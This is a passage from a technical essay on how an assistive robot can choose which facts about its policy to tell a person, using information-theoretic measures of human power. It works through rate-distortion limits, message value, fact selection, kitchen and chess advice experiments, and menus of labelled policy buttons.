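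Its assumptions are also demanding. Alice and Bob are honest, start from the same probabilities for everything, and update them perfectly. Each knows what the other would know in every possible state. Aaronson shows how unlike people they are with an example in which Bob puts the chance of some event at 5% and Alice says 90%. She should expect his next estimate to average 90%. Aaronson also gives a method for agents with limited computing power, but he calls it impractical because the time it takes grows so fast as ε shrinks.

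Alice and Bob can also agree and both be wrong. Two people who ignored all their evidence and gave an estimate of one half would agree at once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate they agree on is roughly correct. The theorem also covers only one quantity at a time, so after agreeing about the key, the person and the robot would need another conversation about the back door. Exact agreement requires each of them, in the worst case, to send everything they know.

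A person who asks as they go also gets some answers too late. Suppose someone is planning a morning of ten steps, each of which can turn out one of two ways by chance. If they ask at every step, they need only ten answers, but whether to set out may depend on what the robot would do at step eight. To plan for every possibility in advance, they need an answer for each of 1,023 states. They must also think of the right questions. Amir and colleagues observe that systems for querying an agent's policy require a good deal of skill, knowledge and effort from the user. Someone who has never imagined that the robot might lock the garden gate at eleven will not ask about it. Each exchange also takes time and attention, even when the question is a good one.

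### Accepting some mistakes

So far the person has had to learn every action exactly. If they can tolerate some mistakes, the robot can say less, and *rate-distortion theory*, a branch of information theory, gives the minimum it must say. The *rate* is the number of bits per decision. The *distortion* measures how far the person's understanding of the policy differs from the actual policy.

Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi (2022), in *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits*, apply the theory to policies. In their setting, a decision-maker sees the situations of many agents and sends messages to a controller, which cannot see the situations but has to choose the agents' actions. The owner of a website, for example, sees who is visiting and tells an advertising firm which advertisement to show each visitor. The least number of bits per decision is

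$$R(D)=\min_{Q:\;d(Q,P)\le D} I(S;A)$$

P is the original policy and Q is the policy that the controller ends up following. The formula considers every Q whose distortion d is no more than the permitted amount D, and picks the one with the smallest *mutual information* between the state S and the action A. Mutual information measures how much the state reveals about the action:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

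H(A) is the uncertainty about the action, in bits, for someone who knows the policy but not the state. H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the state. If an agent does the same thing in every state, the mutual information is zero and the decision-maker doesn't need to send anything.

In one simulation by Pase and colleagues, there are 16 equally likely situations and 16 available actions. One action is best in the first eight situations and another is best in the other eight. Naming either the situation or one of the 16 actions would take four bits. But only two actions are ever best, and they are equally likely, so H(A) is 1. The situation determines which one is best, so H(A | S) is 0, and the decision-maker needs to send only 1 bit per decision. Pase and colleagues prove that with any less, the agents keep making mistakes that reduce their reward at a steady rate,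 however much the decision-maker learns.

If the controller may choose the wrong action 11% of the time, the formula gives a much lower rate. Someone who knows the situation is now slightly unsure of the action, and this uncertainty is

$$H(A\mid S)=-0.11\log_2 0.11-0.89\log_2 0.89\approx 0.50$$

so the decision-maker needs only 1 − 0.50, or about half a bit, per decision. The first few mistakes save the most. Allowing 1% of actions to be wrong cuts the message by 8%, and allowing 5% cuts it by 29%. At 50% the controller can toss a coin and needs no message.

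A robot cannot send half a bit about a single decision. A code can approach the formula's limit only by encoding many decisions together, and a person could not decode such a message by ear, so a spoken message would have to be cruder. Suppose a robot brings the key on some mornings and stays upstairs on others, with no pattern. For every three mornings, it says only which of the two it will do more often, which takes a third of a bit per morning. In two of the eight possible sequences, the robot does the same thing on all three mornings. In the other six there is one exception, so the person is wrong a quarter of the time on average. The best possible code at the same rate would be wrong about 17% of the time.

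The formula also shows that better policies can take more bits to send. In *Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022), Pase and colleagues studied a decision-maker learning which action was best in each situation. At first it had no reason to treat the situations differently, so the rate it needed was close to zero. As it learned, the rate rose to 1 bit with two best actions, 3 bits with eight, and 4 bits with 16. A robot that learns to fit its help more closely to the circumstances will also have more to explain.

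### Sending actions or describing the rule

The decision-maker in Pase and colleagues' setup needs only one bit per decision because it sends actions as situations arise. A robot that commits to a policy has to describe a rule in advance, so it can't avoid the million-row table this way. For 16 situations and two actions, a table of the rule takes 16 bits. A person who has learned the rule and can see which situation they are in needs no further messages, so after 16 decisions the rule has taken no more bits than sending the actions one by one.

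With twenty facts and four actions, the comparison is reversed. Sending an action takes two bits and sending the whole table takes 2.1 million, so sending the table takes fewer bits only after about a million decisions, or 96 years at thirty decisions a day. In any one year the robot would meet at most about 1% of the states, but it cannot tell the person beforehand which ones.

Announcing each action as it comes up therefore requires far less communication, but the person may hear too late to plan around it. If the robot speaks up only when it is on the stairs with the key in its hand, the person in the hall may already have gone to the back door.

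Pase and colleagues' practical scheme combines the two methods. The decision-maker sorts the situations into a few groups, gives each group one rule for choosing actions, and sends the controller these rules in advance. Each later message only has to name a group. They note that sending the rules also takes bits, so the scheme is efficient only if the rules are used for enough decisions, and the decision-maker resends them only when the policy has changed considerably. In the simulation with two best actions, which had 50 agents and 400 rounds, one version of this scheme used 1 bit per decision and did better than a decision-maker with no limit on what it could send. They suggest this was because two rules were enough for all 16 situations. Another version, which used a different measure of the difference between policies, failed to settle on the best policy.

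A rule sent in advance takes a long time to tell even if some mistakes are allowed. For a table of twenty facts and four actions with no pattern, accepting 11% wrong rows shortens the message from 2.1 million bits to about 1.4 million, or from 15 hours of speech to 10. Even if half the rows may be wrong, the robot still has to talk for an hour and a half. These figures treat all wrong rows equally, although a mistake about the key can keep the person from reaching their goal and a mistake about the hall light may have no effect on it. The robot can save much more time by leaving out whatever makes no difference to what people can achieve.

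## Which facts about the policy help a person reach goals

A fact about a robot's policy helps a person if it leads them to a better plan. Suppose a robot waters the plants every morning and fetches the workshop key once a month. Nobody arranges their day around the watering, but when the robot fetches the key, whether a person in the hall waits or walks round depends on whether they know what it is doing. If the robot has time for only one sentence, it should mention the key, even though it waters the plants more often.

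### The value of a message

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power makes this comparison exact. The *value of a message* m is the person's power once they have heard it and planned again, minus their power if the robot says nothing:

$$\text{value}(m)=\text{power}(\text{after } m)-\text{power}(\text{silence})$$

The robot calculates a message's value by working out, for each goal on its list, what the person would believe after hearing the message, which plan they would then choose, and how often that plan would succeed given what the robot will actually do. Telling the person about the key raises the sum of these success rates on the three-goal list from 2.36 to 3, so the message's value is log₂(3/2.36), or about 0.35 bits.

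A message has zero value if it doesn't change the person's plan for any goal. The robot behaves the same way whether or not it speaks, so each plan succeeds as often as before. This is true however often the behaviour occurs and however much of the policy the message describes. A message also has no value if it only tells the person what they already expect. For example, if the robot has brought the key nine times out of ten, telling the person the next morning that it will bring the key doesn't change their plan. Researchers who teach people by showing examples of behaviour use a similar test to choose single states, looking for those where the choice of action matters most.

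The value of a message can also be negative. In the two-door case, a robot that committed only to leaving door B alone lowered the person's chance of getting out from 0.8 to 0.7. If the person's only other goal is staying inside, the value of that message is log₂(1.49/1.64), or about −0.14 bits.

A false statement could score well on this measure. The person with β = 5, for example, did slightly better when they wrongly believed that the back door would stay bolted. The formula does not penalise deception, so the designer has to limit the robot to comparing true statements.

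### Effects on what the robot and the person share

The robot can discard most of its policy before it compares any messages. Stefan Witwicki and Edmund Durfee (2010) studied agents whose tasks overlap in only a few places. Their method, *influence-based abstraction*, replaces each agent's full policy with its *influence*, which is the policy's effect on the variables the agent shares with others. In the household, the robot's battery level and its route between the bedrooms concern only the robot, while the key and the doors are shared. If two robot policies affect the shared variables in the same way, any plan the person could make succeeds equally often under either, so the person doesn't need to know which one the robot is following.

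For the workshop, the person needs to know only when the key will reach the hall. In quarter-hour steps, it can arrive at 11:15, 11:30, 11:45 or noon, or not at all. Telling the person which of these five possibilities will happen takes at most 2.3 bits, compared with 2.1 million for the policy table with twenty facts. If the robot's behaviour is partly random, the robot's influence is a set of five probabilities, one for each possibility.

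The influence is longer if the robot responds to the person. For example, the robot might come down with the key only if it can still hear someone in the hall. Frans Oliehoek, Witwicki and Leslie Kaelbling extended the method to such cases by letting the probabilities depend on the relevant part of the past. If the robot decides each quarter-hour based on whether the person was in the hall at each check so far, it needs a probability for each of the 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 possible records over four checks. Each further check roughly doubles the total.

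An exact influence is enough for the person to find their best plan, but they may need much less. The person in the hall only has to know whether the chance of the key is above 0.6. A robot that does not guess the person's goal has to treat a variable as shared if it is relevant to any goal on the list. In a home where the robot cooks, cleans and locks up, nearly every variable may be shared. Influence-based abstraction therefore removes the facts that no one could use, but the robot still has to choose which of the remaining facts to tell.

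### Messages that help with different goals

Suppose a person has reached one goal and has a 0.5 chance of reaching each of three others. The robot has time for one message. Message A would raise one of these chances to 0.9, and message B would raise two of them to 0.7.

| | C for the three open goals | Power with ζ = 2 | Power with ζ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.81 bits | 1.32 bits |
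| Message A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.21 bits | 1.54 bits |
| Message B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.16 bits | 1.54 bits |

With ζ at 2, the sum for message A is 1 + 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.31, and the sum for message B is 1 + 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.25 = 2.23, so A is worth 0.40 bits and B 0.35. Both messages add 0.4 to the total of the chances, so they would tie with ζ at 1. With ζ at 2, A is worth more because it makes one goal dependable. To match A, message B would have to raise the chances of its two goals to about 0.73 each.

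The choice between A and B therefore depends on ζ. A designer who thought people cared equally about every increase in their chances would have no reason to prefer A. The goal the person has already attained adds the same 1 to both sums, so it affects how many bits each message is worth but not which is worth more. With several people in the house, the robot would also have to weigh one person's gain against another's.

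The table gives the three open goals equal weight. Heitzig and Potham allow for a middle course, in which the robot replaces the plain sum with an average weighted by its beliefs about the person's actual goal. Let p be the probability that the person wants the goal that message A helps with, and let the other two goals share the rest. Message A raises the term for its goal from 0.25 to 0.81, which adds 0.56p to the weighted average. Message B raises each of the other two terms from 0.25 to 0.49, which adds 0.24(1 − p). Message B is better whenever p is below 0.3. If the robot considers the three goals equally likely, p is 0.33 and it sends A, but slight evidence against the goal that A helps with reverses the choice.

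That sensitivity is one reason to ignore such beliefs, since the evidence for them is often poor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations in which a person with one of five goals took the action most likely to achieve it. Identifying one goal out of five takes 2.32 bits, and an observer who saw the outcome learned 0.50 bits on average. Randomness in the outcomes hid another 1.69 bits, and the remaining 0.14 were lost because different goals sometimes called for the same action. A robot that watched for longer might learn more. If the robot guesses wrong and sends B to someone who wanted the first goal, that person's chance of reaching it stays at 0.5 when it could have been 0.9.

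Weak evidence can still improve the robot's choices on average if the robot gives it no more weight than it deserves. When p is close to 0.3, the two messages are worth nearly the same, so choosing the wrong one loses little. When p is far from 0.3, a robot that ignores the evidence may choose a much less useful message. For example, if it sees someone rattling the workshop door but uses its one sentence to tell them about tea, it can't tell them about the workshop.

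A robot without beliefs does not treat all goals alike either, because the designer's list gives them weights. If the designer enters one of message B's goals twice, B adds 3 × 0.24 = 0.72 to the sum, which exceeds A's 0.56. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding a separate list by making every state in the world model a goal. The weights then depend on how finely the model divides the world, which is no more neutral.

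A robot has more reason to ignore its beliefs about a person's goals when it chooses its policy than when it chooses what to say about that policy. If it guesses the goal wrong, its policy can block something the person needs, but a true message usually leaves them as well off as if the robot had said nothing. A designer could therefore have the robot plan for every goal on the list and use its beliefs only to decide which parts of the plan to mention. Heitzig and Potham suggest instead adjusting how fast the robot learns and unlearns its beliefs, which gradually moves it from serving all goals to serving the most likely one.

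### Facts that help only together

A robot with time for several sentences could pick the most valuable fact, then the one that adds most to it, and so on until its time runs out. This fails when facts are useful only in combination.

Suppose the workshop also has a side entrance with an outer and an inner door. Both are usually locked, but today the robot will unlock them. The person thinks each door has a 0.5 chance of being open, so they give the side entrance a 0.25 chance and plan to use the back door, which has a 0.6 chance of working. If the robot mentions only the outer door, their estimate for the side entrance rises to 0.5, which is still below 0.6, so they use the back door anyway and the message doesn't help them. The same is true if the robot mentions only the inner door. If it mentions both, the person takes the side entrance and is certain to get in.

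Now the person has a fourth goal, to have tea before the courier comes, and a 0.5 chance of reaching it. If the robot says when it will boil the kettle, that chance rises to 0.6. The robot has time for two sentences.

| What the robot mentions | Sum with ζ = 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Outer door only, or inner door only | 2.61 | 0 |
| Kettle only | 2.72 | 0.06 bits |
| Kettle and one door | 2.72 | 0.06 bits |
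| Both doors | 3.25 | 0.32 bits |

A robot that picks one fact at a time first picks the fact about the kettle, because no other fact is useful alone. It then has one sentence left, which is not enough to explain both doors. The facts it picks provide less than a fifth of the value it could have achieved.

Facts can also overlap. Suppose the robot will bring the key and will also unlock the side entrance, which has only one door. Knowing either fact is enough for the person to get into the workshop, so the second adds nothing. A robot that ranked facts by their separate values would waste a sentence on the second. It can avoid this by picking one fact at a time and recalculating the values of the remaining facts after each choice.

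The sure way to find the best set of facts is to try every set, but the number of sets grows quickly. There are 142,506 ways to choose five facts from 30, and about 75 million ways to choose five from 100. For each set, the robot has to work out how the person would replan for every goal.

Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, choose a whole set of statements at once by a faster method. In one of their examples, a person is trying to leave a burning building and does not know where the fires are. Their algorithm, SPEAR, estimates what the person believes, simulates the route they would take and lists the dangerous places on it. It then solves this problem:

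$$\min_x\;\sum_j c_j x_j+L\sum_k\sum_j v_{kj}x_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j u_{ij}x_j\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here x_j is 1 if the algorithm includes statement j and 0 otherwise, and c_j is the penalty for including it, such as its length. u_ij is 1 if statement j warns about dangerous place i, so the condition after "subject to" requires at least one warning for every dangerous place. v_kj is 1 if statement j would also discourage the person from taking step k of the route they should take. L is a large number that heavily penalizes such statements.

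SPEAR's set has to cover every place on the list of things the person has wrong, so SPEAR cannot stop halfway as the robot with the kettle did. If both side doors were on the list, a set that mentioned only one would not be a solution. Tabrez and colleagues report that SPEAR is several orders of magnitude faster than the nearest earlier method and can handle much larger problems. It is faster because it does not calculate the value of each set. However, it needs to know where the person is trying to go. With many possible goals, the robot would have to correct the person's route to each one.

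An imprecise statement is sometimes enough. In the fire example, "the center hallway is on fire" covers some places where there is no fire, but the person still takes the best route. Tabrez and colleagues suggest that a visitor who doesn't know the building may understand a broad warning better than the exact location of the fire. A robot that makes commitments can't exaggerate like this without saying something false, but it could get much of the same benefit from a vague but true statement, such as "there is fire in the center hallway".

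### Informative messages and useful ones

A robot needs to model the person's plans because the message that conveys the most information about its policy can be useless to them. Suppose the robot waters the plants in one of 16 equally likely orders, and the person thinks it as likely as not that the key is coming. Naming the order conveys 4 bits of information and saying whether the key is coming conveys 1 bit, but the person can use only the message about the key.

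Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*, deal with part of this problem by weighting the information. They consider a robot that searches a disaster site and reports to a human operator, who wants to hear about each victim but not about every pile of rubble. The robot scores a report by how much it reduces the operator's *weighted entropy*:

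$$S_w(p)=-\sum_i w_i\,p_i\log p_i$$

Each p_i is the probability that the operator assigns to one possible state of the site, and the weight w_i is how much the operator wants to know about that state. When all weights equal 1, the formula is the ordinary measure of uncertainty. The robot learns the weights by trying reports and seeing how the operator scores them.

Weights can make the robot talk about the key and leave out the plants, but they cannot determine when news of the key is useful. If the person thinks the key has a 0.5 chance of coming, learning that it will come removes 1 bit of uncertainty and gives them 0.35 bits of power. If they think the chance is 0.7, the same news removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty but gives them no power, because they were going to wait anyway. A weight on the key cannot reflect this difference, because it depends on whether the news moves the person across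 the 0.6 threshold. Scoring reports by information is reasonable in Chitnis and colleagues' model, where the operator cannot affect the site and so has no plan to improve, but not for a person deciding where to go.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also separate information from success. They study *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the person's goal G and the sequence of states ξ. It measures how much someone who watched everything that happened could learn about which goal the person was pursuing. High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success, because what happens can depend closely on the person's goal without helping them reach it.

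Suppose a drinks machine has a tea button and a coffee button. Each delivers the right drink nine times in ten and otherwise nothing. People are equally likely to want either drink. An observer can tell what a person wanted from the drink that comes out, but learns nothing if none does, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, people who want tea press the tea button and get coffee nine times in ten. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer what each person wanted from the drink, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But nobody gets the drink they want, so C falls from 0.9 to 0 for both goals.

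Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any number of goals. Goal revelation depends on the collection of outcomes that the goals lead to, while attainment also depends on which outcome belongs to which goal. Permuting the outcomes among the goals therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged. If pursuing one goal never achieved another by accident before the permutation, C falls to zero for every goal that no longer leads to its own outcome. It falls to zero for all goals only if the permutation changes every goal's outcome. Swapping two drinks out of four, for example, would leave the other two buttons working.

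The theorem assumes that people go on pressing the same buttons. Someone who learned about the swap would press the other one and again get the right drink nine times in ten. If they have already attained one other goal, the message "the buttons are swapped" raises the sum from 1 to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62 and increases their power by 1.39 bits. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, so a robot that judged its messages by goal revelation would have no reason to send this one.

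The relation between information and success does hold in one direction. If people usually get what they are trying for, an observer can usually tell from the outcome what they were trying for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put this into a chain of bounds:

$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

B(s) is a minimum calculated from human power in state s, and I(G; ξ | s) is goal revelation. The third quantity, *directed information*, measures only how much the person's actions A influence later states. The last quantity is empowerment.

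The first inequality comes from guessing. The observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came about. If there are N equally likely goals and this guess is wrong at most a fraction e of the time, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

where h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. The formula applies as long as e is no more than the error rate of random guessing, and above that B is zero. For the working drinks machine, N is 2 and e is 0.1, so B is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, safely below the actual 0.9. For the miswired machine B is zero. The second inequality holds because the person's goal affects the world only through their actions, so outcomes cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions have put into them. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, including the way the person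 does act.

This proof requires that no sequence of states satisfies two goals and that the person has not attained any goal at the start. Under those conditions, high human power guarantees some goal revelation and some empowerment. But neither goal revelation nor empowerment guarantees any power. The miswired machine is a counterexample for goal revelation, and the seven useless switches are a counterexample for empowerment.

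The measures differ in ordinary situations as well as in extreme ones like the drinks machine. In the 50,000 random situations, which included no swapped outcomes and no useless switches, the chain held every time. Average empowerment was 0.59 bits, average goal revelation 0.50 and the average minimum 0.27. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then divided the situations into groups of 50. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same situation highest in 58% of the groups, while goal revelation and the minimum, which rises with human power, did so in only 42%. The measures ranked situations rather than messages, but a robot that used information as a stand-in for power would probably make similar mistakes when choosing what to say.

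### One tip for a virtual kitchen

Choosing a message by its effect on what people achieve works with real people, at least in a game. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) used an algorithm to pick a single tip from a very good policy and showed it to players. The tip told players what to do, whereas a household robot would describe its own behaviour. The selection problem is the same because the full policy is too long to convey and the listener has to fit one piece of it into their own plan.

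Players managed a kitchen with a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and had to complete four burger orders in as few time steps as possible. For each burger, a worker has to chop the meat, cook it and plate it, in that order. The chef is quick at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, and the server is the reverse. The fewest steps possible is 20, or 34 in a harder version where the chef leaves after two rounds.

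The researchers recorded 355 people playing without tips. Their algorithm tested every tip of the form "in these states, take this action" on the recorded games. Wherever a tip applied, the algorithm replaced the player's action with the tip's action. It then gave each action a score, Q\*, the total result of taking that action and playing perfectly afterward. The algorithm chose the tip with the highest average score. This method assumes that following the tip does not much change which states a player reaches.

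New players, 1,317 in the normal version and 1,011 in the harder one, then saw either the algorithm's tip, one of two comparison tips, or no tip. One comparison tip came from the experienced players, who had picked it as the most helpful of 13 or 14 tips. The other came from a simpler algorithm, which scored each action by how often the best policy takes it. No one told the players where their tip came from.

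| Source of the tip | Normal version | Without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, by effect on the result | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Experienced players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Simpler algorithm, by frequency | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

In the normal version, players with the algorithm's tip took 22.5 steps on average in the last round, significantly fewer than any other group. Of these players, 35% found the best possible solution, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. The difference was much larger once the chef had left. Players with the algorithm's tip averaged 37.1 steps, and 19% of them found the best solution, compared with less than 1% in every other group. Players without a tip needed four rounds to play as well as players with the algorithm's tip did in their first.

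The comparison tips failed, and one of them shows that telling people something a good policy often does can be worse than telling them nothing. "Sous-chef should plate twice" correctly describes what the best policy does, but players who saw it did worse than players who saw no tip. The tip concerns the end of the game, when it is too late to fix the delay in cooking.

The tip "Server should cook once" was wrong, because the server has to cook twice, but players followed it more readily than the algorithm's tip. Players without any tip also tended to have the server cook once, so the tip mostly matched what people would have done anyway. The experienced players had the better tip on their list but did not choose it. People are therefore poor judges of which facts improve their results.

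Bastani and colleagues also checked whether players went beyond the tip. The best solution without the chef includes having the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. Players who had read only that the server should cook twice increasingly did both, and did so more than players without a tip. Players with the tip about plating followed it but did not discover the rest. The structure of the game may partly explain this, because a server who is cooking leaves the sous-chef free to plate. But that is also a reason to choose a fact that helps people work out the others.

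Players took time to benefit from the algorithm's tip, and the share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds without the chef. In an earlier version of the study, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), some players explain that they ignored the tip at first because the server cooks so slowly. One wrote, "I didn't believe that it would actually help but it did." The most valuable facts are often surprising, since an unsurprising fact seldom changes a plan, but people are slow to act on surprising advice.

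Pressing people to follow the tip helped little. In a follow-up with 1,496 players, paying them to comply in the first two rounds after the chef left raised compliance in the last round by 18% but saved 0.4 steps. Paying players and telling them that top players had followed the tip raised compliance by 13% and saved 0.01 steps. Players who complied without understanding why did not adjust the rest of their plan, so a robot cannot tell from compliance alone whether a message helped.

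The game was a simple test of the idea. Every player had the same known goal, the bonus depended on speed, and nothing happened by chance. The experiment therefore does not show that people with many different goals would gain from a message chosen for its value in bits of power.

### Advice for people who will make mistakes

The score that picked the kitchen tips assumes perfect play after the tip, which real players seldom manage. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, criticise the method on this point. They value advice by what the person is likely to do next:

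$$\Delta(s,a)=Q^{H}(s,a)-V^{H}(s)$$

V^H(s) is the expected result if the person continues from state s in their usual way. Q^H(s, a) is the expected result if they take action a first and then continue as usual. The difference, Q^H(s, a) − V^H(s), is how much that person can expect to gain from following advice to take action a.

The two methods can give different results for the household. One message might describe a route that always works if the person takes four turnings correctly, and another might describe a route that needs no turnings but works only eight times in ten. The first message is better for someone who never makes a mistake. But a person who gets each turning right nine times in ten will complete the first route with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the second message is better for them. C already accounts for this because the modelled person also makes mistakes.

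Narayanan and colleagues tested their method in chess, where the best programs are far stronger than any person. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of different strengths would move and how their games would end. In simulations, replacing a few of a player's moves with their method's choices gave better results than replacing them with those of Stockfish, a leading chess program. In an experiment with 20 people and 600 games, their method significantly improved the results of weak and average players, and did as well as Stockfish's moves for strong players. The assistant made these moves for the players, so the experiment shows how strongly the quality of advice depends on the person's later mistakes, but not whether people would have taken the advice.

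Narayanan and colleagues' formula is exact only if the assistant intervenes once. With several interventions, the value of each depends on the others, as it did with the two side doors. The formula scores each one as if no more will follow, which is a reasonable approximation if interventions are rare. In their simulations, the method still beat the alternatives when the assistant could make up to half of the moves. The approximation may suit chess because one good move usually helps even if no other follows, whereas unlocking only one of the two doors does not help at all.

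## Offering a few labelled behaviours to choose from

A robot can also use a limited channel by offering several policies and letting the person pick one. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that has k buttons, each labelled with a policy. Pressing a button commits the robot to that policy. This suits a robot that does not guess the person's goal, because the person supplies the missing information. Pressing one of four buttons sends the robot up to two bits of information.

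### Buttons with and without labels

In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can do task A or task B for a person who wants one of them. If the robot simply does A, only one of the two goals succeeds and the person's power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With two labelled buttons, a perfectly rational person gets whichever task they want and has 1 bit of power.

If the buttons do different things but have no labels, the person can only guess which to press. Each goal then succeeds half the time, so with ζ at 2 the sum is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 and power is −1 bit. By this measure, unlabelled buttons are worse than no buttons, because one reliable goal scores higher than two that each succeed half the time. This is true even though someone equally likely to want A or B would get their wish half the time in either case.

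It doesn't matter which button stands for which task, as long as the person knows which is which. When ζ is 2, labelled buttons do better than a robot that always does A only if the person presses the right button more than 71% of the time, which requires a β of about 0.9.

### Choosing which policies to offer

A perfectly rational person presses the button that gives their goal the best chance. Writing π₁ to πₖ for the policies on the buttons, the person's power is

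$$\text{power}=\log_2\sum_g\Big(\max_{i=1,\dots,k} C(g\mid\pi_i)\Big)^{\zeta}$$

and the robot looks for the k policies that make this largest. There are usually far too many policies to try every set, so Heitzig and Potham suggest a variant of *k-means clustering*, a standard method for sorting data points into k groups around k centres. Here the goals are the points and the policies are the centres:

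1. Pick k goals at random and give each its own button.
2. For each button, find the policy that works best for the goals assigned to it.
3. Move every goal to the button whose policy gives it the best chance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing much changes.

Neither step can lower the sum. Step 2 raises each group's total or leaves it unchanged, and step 3 moves a goal only if the move doesn't lower that goal's contribution. Because the number of policies is finite, the sum must eventually stop rising.

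Suppose a person has a job to do in one of six rooms along a corridor and needs a ladder that only the robot can carry. The robot has six policies, one for each room. If it takes the ladder to room j, a person whose job is in room i finishes with probability 1 − 0.2 × |i − j|, so each room of distance lowers that probability by 20 percentage points. The table shows the best choice of buttons when ζ = 2.

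| Number of buttons | Rooms on the buttons | Sum | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.16 | 1.66 bits |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | 4.56 | 2.19 bits |
| 3 | 2, 4 and 6 | 4.92 | 2.30 bits |
| 6 | all | 6.00 | 2.58 bits |

The second button adds 0.53 bits, and the next four together add about 0.4. With k buttons, the gain over the best single policy is at most log₂ k bits, because the sum for k buttons is at most the total of the buttons' separate sums, and none of those can exceed the sum for the best single policy.

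### Where the procedure gets stuck

Whether the procedure finds the best pair depends on where it starts. If it starts with rooms 3 and 4, rooms 1 to 3 go to one button and rooms 4 to 6 to the other. The best policies for these groups are the ones for rooms 2 and 5, so the procedure finds the best pair in one round.

Now suppose the robot starts with the policies for rooms 1 and 2. Only room 1 stays with the first button. The other five rooms go to the second, whose best policy is then the one for room 4. Room 2 then moves to the first button, which gives it 0.8 instead of 0.6, so the groups are rooms 1 and 2 and rooms 3 to 6. Taking the ladder to room 2 would be exactly as good for the first group as taking it to room 1, and room 5 would be exactly as good for the second group as room 4. If the robot changes a policy only for a better one, it stops here, with 2.10 bits instead of 2.19. To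 reach 2.19, it would have to change both buttons' policies and then move room 3 to the first group.

This result doesn't depend on the ties. If the policies for rooms 2 and 5 worked only 99% of the time in their own rooms, rooms 1 and 4 would be strictly the best choices for their groups. The procedure would still stop there, although the buttons for rooms 2 and 5 would together give 2.18 bits.

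Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Sum-of-Minimum Optimization*, study how to choose k solutions so that each of many objectives can use the one that suits it best. They warn that this kind of alternation can end far from the best answer, so they choose the starting points more carefully. They pick the first at random, and each later pick is more likely to be an objective that the earlier choices serve badly. If the robot in the corridor starts with room 1 and measures how badly it serves each room by 1 − C², the chance that it picks room 2 next falls from 20% to 9%. But the chance that it picks room 4, and gets stuck immediately, rises slightly to 22%. Ding and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method, but only for smooth, bowl-shaped cost functions, and those of a robot's policies may not have that shape. A simpler precaution is to run the procedure from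 several random starts and keep the best result.

Extra runs take a lot of computation, however, because finding the best policy for a group of goals is a full planning problem. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, face the same problem with language models, whose users weight qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour differently. They want a small set of models that includes a nearly ideal one for every weighting. Their algorithm, PALM, lays out a grid of weightings and trains a new model only where it cannot prove that an existing one is good enough. It then discards the models it doesn't need. In one test it covered a grid of 14,911 weightings by training 11 or 12 models and keeping five. Replacing the discarding step with clustering generally gave worse results.

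PALM limits the loss for the worst-served user, whereas Heitzig and Potham's robot maximises a sum over goals. A set with a worst-case guarantee is usually called a *portfolio*. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) defines an α-approximate portfolio as one in which, for every objective, some policy achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible value. In the corridor, the buttons for rooms 2 and 5 meet this standard with α = 0.8, and those for rooms 1 and 4 only with α = 0.6. Both criteria rank the same pair higher here, but maximising a sum can select a set that serves one unusual goal badly in order to help many ordinary ones a little. A designer who wants every user to have a useful button therefore has a reason to add a worst-case limit.

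Kim and colleagues suggest offering such a set as a "menu of presets" to users who cannot say what weights they want. One of their examples shows why the presets should differ in behaviour, not just in settings. Three models were made with evenly spaced weightings of two qualities, but the middle one answered a question about killing rabbits for fun almost exactly as one of the extremes did. PALM instead set the middle weighting at about 70 to 30, and that model gave a distinct answer.

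### How long the menu should be

If people never made mistakes, another button could only help. Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 7 concerns a boundedly rational person who chooses between k options, each of which is certain to achieve a different goal. The option they want has value 1 and the others have value 0, so they pick the right one with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

All k goals have this same chance of success, so the person's power is log₂(k p^ζ). A longer menu raises k but lowers p. Setting the slope to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and therefore

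$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With β at 3 and ζ at 2, the best menu has 19 options.

| Options | Chance of getting the intended one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

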